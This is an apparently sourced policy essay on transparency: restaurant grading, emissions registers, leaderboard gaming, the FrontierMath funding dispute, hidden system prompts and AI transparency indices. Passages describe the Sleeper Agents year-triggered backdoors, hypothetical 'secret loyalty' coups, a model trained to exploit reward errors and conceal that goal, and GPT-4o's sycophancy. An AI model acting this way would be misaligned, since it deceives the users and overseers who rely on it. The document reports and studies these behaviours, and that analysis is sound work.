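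Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years, but customers rarely saw the results. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county acted within weeks, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card to put in its window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the score itself. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately. Others required it later, and until then restaurants could choose whether to display it.

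Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and sales tax data. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but much of this came from a change in the scoring rules in 1997. After adjusting for that change, they attributed a rise of 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.25 points to voluntary ones.

Compulsory display of hygiene grade cards gave restaurant owners a financial reason to care about their grades. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score didn't affect its revenue. Once display was compulsory, A restaurants earned 5.7% more than they had before the cards, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, while B restaurants earned 0.7% more and C restaurants 1% less.

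Where display was voluntary, restaurants with low grades seemed to suffer much less. Jin and Leslie think customers may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Dye's model predicts this kind of mistake, since a business can hide a bad result as long as people believe there may be no result.

Inspectors also changed their behavior after the county introduced the cards. A remarkable number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, most plausibly because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have missed the grade by a point or two. Since some of the improvement in scores therefore came from lenient grading, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records to find out whether kitchens had become safer.

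In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After a fuller analysis, Jin and Leslie concluded that compulsory grade cards had reduced these admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

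But Ho and colleagues found that the result did not hold up. The original comparison depended on a simple calculation:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (comparison area after − comparison area before)

The last part estimates what would have happened in Los Angeles without the cards, so the comparison area must have been following the same trend beforehand. The rest of California was not, because one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California, including Los Angeles, while Northern California had no such outbreak. The outbreak peaked around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to a single large egg ranch, and producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so they cover the long decline but not the peak.

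Ho and colleagues collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. As a placebo test, they applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced the cards, although none had changed its grading policy in the period. The method still produced an "effect" of roughly a quarter, about the same as for Los Angeles in their data. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, twice as fast as in Los Angeles.

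The effect disappeared when they used those southern counties for comparison, because the average logarithm of food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, a drop of about 17%.

Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, stood by their finding that illness had declined in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They agreed that the difference between Los Angeles and its southern neighbours was insignificant, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there as well. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that the supposed effect appeared everywhere at full size in the first quarter of 1998. That timing is hard to explain, because even restaurants in Los Angeles had no card to display about 85% of the time during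 that quarter.

The critics are more convincing, because the decline in hospital admissions began years before the cards and also happened in places that never had them. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and restaurant takings, and had no evidence against them. The cards therefore probably did change scores and where people ate, but there is no good evidence that they kept people out of hospital. Frontier developers could also raise a published safety score without reducing harm, especially if whoever awards it is reluctant to fail them.

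### Registers of pollution

Pollution registers are closer to AI in one respect, because most of the harm falls on people who aren't the polluter's customers. Since 2010 the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has made large industrial sites measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. The program doesn't limit emissions, so any change in conduct should come from reporting or publication.

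Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied American power plants from 2004 to 2018. During this period, a new programme began requiring reports only from plants that emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The government already collected emissions data from plants above and below this threshold, so the researchers could compare the two groups before and after the programme began. The older data were public but awkward to use, so the study tests the effect of making information prominent and easy to compare, rather than of disclosing it for the first time.

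Plants in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to exempt plants. The cut was 10% at plants owned by listed companies, which would make sense if investors were applying pressure. But companies that owned plants on both sides of the threshold cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them by 25% to 56% at the plants that didn't.

If the programme caused that increase, the 7% overstates how much the reporting plants improved, because the exempt plants were the comparison group. But exempt plants are small emitters, so a large percentage rise there could add less pollution than a modest cut at a large plant removes. The study is good evidence that companies respond to publicity, but weaker evidence of how much total pollution fell.

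Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, examined the same programme, but compared industrial sites in the United States with similar sites in Canada. Emissions fell by 7.9% after the EPA published the data in January 2012. Sites began measuring in 2010 and first reported to the EPA in 2011, but Tomar found no significant fall before publication. That finding is less secure than the main one, because most of these sites had no measurements from before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate their earlier emissions.

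Managers apparently used the published figures to compare their sites with others. Sites that turned out to be dirtier than their peers later cut their emissions more, and the differences within industries shrank by 20% to 31%. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors or customers, which fits poorly with the larger effect that Yang and colleagues found at listed companies. But emissions fell further in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, so companies may have been trying to prevent new laws.

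The Toxics Release Inventory, an older American register of hazardous chemicals, shows why the choice of measure matters. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states circulated the raw data more widely, companies released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to health hardly changed. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, concludes that people have overestimated the register's success. Where the register did lead firms to clean up, the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the data.

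If AI is similar, confidential reports might achieve little when the regulator cannot act on them. The EPA could not order emissions cuts under the greenhouse gas programme, but a regulator that could stop a release or demand a repair might get results without publishing anything. Comparing companies could also help, but AI developers would need to report on common tests, as the industrial sites reported emissions in common units.

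The exempt power plants are the most worrying precedent. A disclosure rule for AI might apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or only to models that the public can use. A developer could then do its riskiest work with a model just below the limit, or one it never releases. Nobody has shown that developers would do this, but the power companies did when the only penalty was publicity.

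## How can secrecy be used to mislead users and the public?

A developer can mislead people without publishing anything false. It can report only its best test result, or change the instructions that steer a chatbot without telling users, who assume they are unchanged. The score or answer people see is real, but they draw the wrong conclusion from it because they don't know about the other results or the new instructions.

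Proving deception requires showing that someone intended the audience to believe something false, and the evidence for that is usually in internal messages that outsiders never see. Most of the known cases therefore support only a weaker charge, that a company withheld information and people formed false beliefs as a result. The same practices can mislead investors, who also read benchmark scores.

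### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn the votes into a score for each model, and its public ranking greatly influences the press and the industry.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the site using records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 to find out which companies were testing unreleased models under false names. They attributed 10 such models to Google and 27 to Meta, all 27 in the month before Meta released Llama 4. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the site's separate ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. A company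 could see the scores of all its private variants and publish only the best.

This inflates a score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of one model. Each copy's score is its true strength plus some random error, because only a limited number of people vote on it. The standard error measures the typical size of that random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of copies will score more than two standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

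1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 46%.

On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true score. Most of this excess comes from the first few copies. The best of two is 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of fifty 2.25.

In a live test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the site that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, publishing only the best score from 27 identical copies would add about 22 points even if the model had not improved.

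In *Our response*, Arena disputed much of the study. It argued that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score exploits this noise.

Arena's objection about the size of the effect is stronger. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a gain of roughly 50 points from testing 20 variants, although their own summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simulated gain does seem too high, since getting 50 points from 20 equally good variants would require a standard error of about 27 points, more than twice what the live test implies. Arena's figure is plausible for variants that have each collected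 many votes, because more votes reduce the noise in their scores.

Arena also argued that the gain fades after release, as people who had no part in selecting the model vote on it. If a model collects as many new votes as it had in testing, a 22-point gain due to luck should shrink by roughly half. But a launch probably gets most of its publicity before that happens.

New votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one people can use. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators announced that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. They added that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

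Testing on the site also gives developers questions and votes that they can use in training. Singh and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different amounts of this data. When its share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Still, the result gives reason to suspect that a model can rise in the ranking without becoming much better at anything else.

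Whether the private testing was secret depends on how closely people read the rules. Arena said it had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could use it. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues also have an interest in the dispute, since many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

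The study shows that Meta tested many variants and that this practice can inflate scores. The researchers couldn't see the private variants' final scores, so they couldn't determine how much Meta gained. Nor does the study show that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

LMArena has since changed its rules. By September 2025, its *Leaderboard Policy* explicitly allowed multiple variants and marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. By April 2026, developers that offered a model on the site shortly before its general release also had to confirm in writing that the released version was identical, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the versions differ.

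However, Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main proposal, which was to publish every score permanently. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still gives developers the results of anonymous tests privately and lets them withdraw a model before its test is finished. Someone who looks up a model's score still can't tell how many unsuccessful versions came before it.

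### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that on 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when earlier models could solve no more than 2%. That same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support.

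In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the people who wrote the benchmark's problems still did not know about OpenAI's role. The post also repeated a second-hand claim that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied and confirmed most of this. Until around the time of o3's launch, the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark or had access to much of it. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the material.

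Epoch AI later gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing and whose solutions it would not share.

Access could help OpenAI even if it kept its promise not to train on the problems. Several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company with the answers can test successive experimental models, see which methods raise the score and build on those. Repeated attempts would then lead to a higher score, as they do when a company publishes the best of 27 variants, and other developers couldn't do the same.

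It is much less clear that o3's score was misleading. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed it was genuine but said that his organisation couldn't vouch for it before running an independent test. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, it scored about 10%. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* reports several innocent explanations from Epoch AI for the gap. OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, or used a different selection of problems. People who expected the product to solve a quarter of the problems were wrong, but OpenAI had at least said in its December livestream that the high score came from "aggressive" computing settings.

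By 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* offered a more direct check by comparing the model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the rest. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% of those whose solutions OpenAI has and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

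This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is imprecise because only 53 problems were held back. For the main set, a rough 95% confidence interval for the advantage on problems OpenAI could study runs from about −5 to +25 points. A moderate benefit from having the solutions could easily go undetected.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish these arrangements without being asked. It has largely done this for FrontierMath. The report on GPT-5.4 states how many problems and solutions OpenAI can see, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses the funding and links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

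That page also records that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. Only twelve problems are public, so outside mathematicians had little chance to find the errors. Publishing all the problems and answers would have let mathematicians check them, but it would also have let companies train on the answers.

The mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath have the strongest complaint, because some might have refused to take part if they had known who would get their work. The contract prevented them from being told in time. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI employees had described FrontierMath as a "strongly held out" test. That description was defensible if the company never trained on the test, but most readers would probably have assumed that OpenAI didn't have the answers.

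### Instructions that users cannot see

A hidden instruction can mislead people about almost anything they ask a model, while a benchmark can mislead them only about how good the model is. Hidden instructions usually go in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long answer about murdered white farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt early that day, which it said violated its policies and values. The company had given a similar explanation in February, blaming a former OpenAI employee for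 a prompt change meant to stop Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation.

xAI restored the earlier prompt, promised tighter reviews and a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change in May had got round the existing review process. xAI's account establishes that somebody deliberately changed what Grok would tell people and that users were not told. But it doesn't establish who did it or on whose behalf, so outsiders can't judge whether the company deceived its users or one employee deceived both.

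The New York Times soon used the published prompts to test Grok, asking it the same 41 political questions with each of the prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Asked in May whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say. With the prompt of 6 July, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. Musk had publicly promised a fix after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused most of the slant.

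An individual user could hardly have found this by chatting. The South African story was easy to notice because it turned up in conversations about baseball, but a modestly slanted answer about taxation looks ordinary. To detect the slant, someone has to know what the system prompts were and ask the same questions under each one.

xAI's published record was incomplete, however. In early July Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI ran experiments to find the cause and blamed three lines in its instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But that line did not appear anywhere in the prompts that xAI had published, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. Since xAI was updating the collection by hand, this may have been carelessness. Either way,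 anyone who relied on the public record to explain Grok's behaviour that week would have been looking at the wrong instructions.

### An update that flattered people

A company can also change a model's behaviour by training it further, which leaves no line of text for anyone to find. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

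*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, such as whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found this account rather thin but was much happier with the one OpenAI published on 2 May. In it, the company explained that a new training signal based on users' ratings had weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the formal tests and a small trial with users looked good. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it hadn't announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

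Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI wanted to deceive anyone. The company had not recognised how badly the model was misleading people about their own ideas. But a person who asked ChatGPT about a business plan on 26 April had no reason to think its encouragement was less reliable than it had been two days earlier. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since launch, all under the same name.

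### What published instructions reveal

When a chatbot praises a terrible poem, outsiders who don't know how the developer wants it to behave can't tell whether the praise is a fault or a deliberate attempt to keep customers happy. A published behaviour specification helps to settle this. OpenAI's model spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so users could complain that GPT-4o was breaking the company's own rules, and OpenAI couldn't easily reply that the model was working as intended. A public specification also lets people object to a rule before it affects their conversations, and notice when a company drops a promise.

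According to Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, in August 2026 Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 5 included a paragraph about the company's suspension of access to two models. The suspension had begun in June and lasted about three weeks, and Anthropic made it to comply with American export controls. The prompt tells Claude to confirm this if asked, to give a fair account instead of a personal opinion, and to refer people to Anthropic's statement. These instructions seem reasonable, but they also govern how a product talks about a dispute between its maker and the government. Because the prompt is public, readers can judge whether the company has been fair.

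Other published instructions show that a company is correcting a behavior, but not what caused it. In April 2026, the instructions for OpenAI's coding agent told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Readers can infer that the model often brought them up, but they would need to know much more about its training to work out why.

The published text may not be everything the model receives either. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's commitment to publish changes doesn't cover the version of Claude that businesses build into their own software. Anthropic's published prompts also leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's service for programmers even though he hadn't supplied it, so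 OpenAI was evidently adding hidden instructions. Another user extracted what appeared to be those instructions, which called for fairly short answers. They were harmless, but programmers who thought they controlled the whole prompt were wrong.

Training can also change a model while the prompt stays the same. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected that the company had other ways of steering the model. A few months later, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and looked for what its maker thought. The company changed the prompt and, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025),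 was also working on a fix to the model itself. Users found out only because the searches were visible, and they would not have had that evidence if training had taught the model Musk's opinions directly.

### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of a much more dangerous form of hidden influence, a "secret loyalty", in which a few people inside an AI company train a model to serve them covertly. The model would behave normally for everyone else, including safety testers, and act on its loyalty only when it had a good opportunity. If the company used the model to help build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. Governments and armed forces might eventually depend on systems that would help a small group seize power.

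Publishing prompts and specifications would do little to prevent this, because the loyalty would be in the model's weights, and the conspirators could publish a good specification without intending to follow it.

No developer is publicly confirmed to have trained such a model. The evidence that it might be possible comes mostly from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave models hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were.

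This is good evidence that a hidden behaviour can survive the methods companies normally use to correct their models. But a secret loyalty would be much harder to build. Inserting a flaw when a particular year appears is a simple rule, whereas a loyal agent would have to identify the conspirators' interests in unfamiliar situations and judge when it was safe to act. The conspirators would also need to keep colleagues from noticing the training data. The Grok episodes suggest that some insiders can change a widely used model without permission, but those changes were to the prompt, and the one in May was so clumsy that the public noticed it the same day.

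In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid admitting it. They asked four teams who didn't know about the goal to investigate. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the goal.

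Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious. A group hiding a real loyalty would also try to destroy or disguise the training data that revealed it. Even so, the result suggests that auditors would be much more likely to find a secret loyalty if they had access to the developer's records and the model itself, which no developer gives to the public.

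## How much do developers disclose?

No developer shows the public its full records, but every large developer publishes something, and several groups have tried to measure how much. The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots.)

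### One hundred questions

The index has 100 indicators, each a question about whether a company has disclosed a particular piece of information. A company gets one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, including training data, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, including its size, capabilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as how many people use the model, how the company wants it to behave, and whether the company discloses misuse.

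Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to write a report addressing every indicator in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled a report themselves from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89% and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

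The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The table gives the scores of nine companies. A dash means the edition did not include the company.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
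| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

The average score overstates how open frontier developers are. The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses. Without them, the 2025 average falls to 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model because they take on its risks when they build on it. IBM also has less to protect than a frontier developer, since it estimates that one of its Granite models cost only about $10 million to build.

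Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three editions. Their average score was 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 in 2025.

### How much of the fall is real?

Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, and the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60.

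Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources, and on some indicators they can earn a point by saying that they lack the information and naming the firm that has it. The new test therefore did not necessarily lower a company's score, and IBM gained 31 points under it.

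The seven companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging 54 points compared with 25 for the six that didn't. This is partly because a company can disclose things that outsiders could hardly find, such as an organisation chart. But the companies that wrote no report also seem to be less open in general. On six indicators where a report could hardly help, such as whether anyone can download the model, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37, though Mistral had also replaced an open flagship model with a closed one.

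In 2024, the researchers asked companies for reports for the first time, and companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of that year's rise in scores. So both the rise and the fall partly reflect how willing companies were to fill in a long questionnaire. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of companies agreed to do so in 2024 and 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Low participation can also reduce transparency itself, because information that a company doesn't report may never become public in any other way.

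The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024, but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a decline, so the examples don't show how common it was.

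There is good evidence that Meta and Mistral became much less open and that OpenAI became somewhat less open. The scores of Anthropic, Google and Amazon changed by six points or less, which is too little to interpret because most of the questions had changed.

The index is also becoming dated, since it covers each company's main model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by mid-October, when *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, still treated the third edition as current.

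### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclose least about their training data. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for basic facts such as its size and the languages in it. They earned 25% for how much people use their models and for what, 26% for computing power, 29% for the models' impact, and 69% for the rules that customers must follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model, while IBM earned all 34.

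Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, that the information is proprietary. Google argued more specifically that the amount of computing power, the number of parameters and a summary of the training data could together reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers. That is plausible for exact figures about a frontier model. Ten of the 13 companies also disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Google said the industry has no standard way to report it. However, an energy figure would also give rivals a rough idea of the computing power used for a model.

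*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of how developers and outsiders evaluate models, found that developers' own reporting on environmental impact and bias was sparse and had declined. Its interviews suggest that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

A legal duty hasn't always been enough either. European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. It found five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source projects. Only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed, and the best was for Apertus, a Swiss model. If small research teams can write a good summary, the work involved is a poor excuse for a company as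 large as Google, though legal and commercial risks may still deter it.

A model that anyone can download may still be poorly documented. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released their main models openly but averaged only 30 points in the 2025 index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

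Information about how people use AI has improved more. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to measure the progress of 13 providers. It found that the leading providers had made significant progress in sharing information about use, and that the public had more information than ever about use and possible effects on jobs. But the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Although providers report child sexual abuse material, for example, the frequency of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

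### Safety tests and system cards

In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. This may be because good capability results help to sell a model, while bad risk results could be used against a company in court. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers couldn't tell whether a model had been trained on the answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of frontier models still rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

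In 2025, Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, OpenAI published no model card for GPT-4.1, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but published its model card only in August. A delay of a few weeks can matter because many customers decide whether to use a model soon after it comes out.

A card can also become outdated when the company changes the model. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an analysis of models from around 2024 by the American policy group ARI, calls this "documentation drift". When Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's test results improved so much that many programmers began calling it Claude 3.6. But the company kept the old name and did not explain what caused the improvement.

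The best system cards had become very detailed by 2026, as the one for Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic published it when it announced the model, which is on time by the usual standard. But wide internal use had begun weeks earlier, so a card published at announcement can still be late for anyone concerned about internal deployment.

Other companies' documentation was more uneven. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July. They found Google DeepMind's model cards slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which included no data on whether its model could do AI research. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai offered little or nothing to assess.

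The leading companies had gaps too. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI did disclose that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The index doesn't track when companies publish their cards, so its grades can't show whether they published them more promptly in 2026.

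### What safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks contain promises about future models, and outsiders can check whether a company keeps them only if they are specific.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

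Many of the frameworks are too vague to test. Companies say they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". If a company says it may consider a pause and then carries on, an outsider can't show that it has broken its word. Companies also describe unacceptable risks with words such as "severe", often without saying how to measure severity. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

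Changes to the frameworks are also hard to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could do more or less than its framework requires. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and based their criteria on a risk management framework that some of them had helped to develop.

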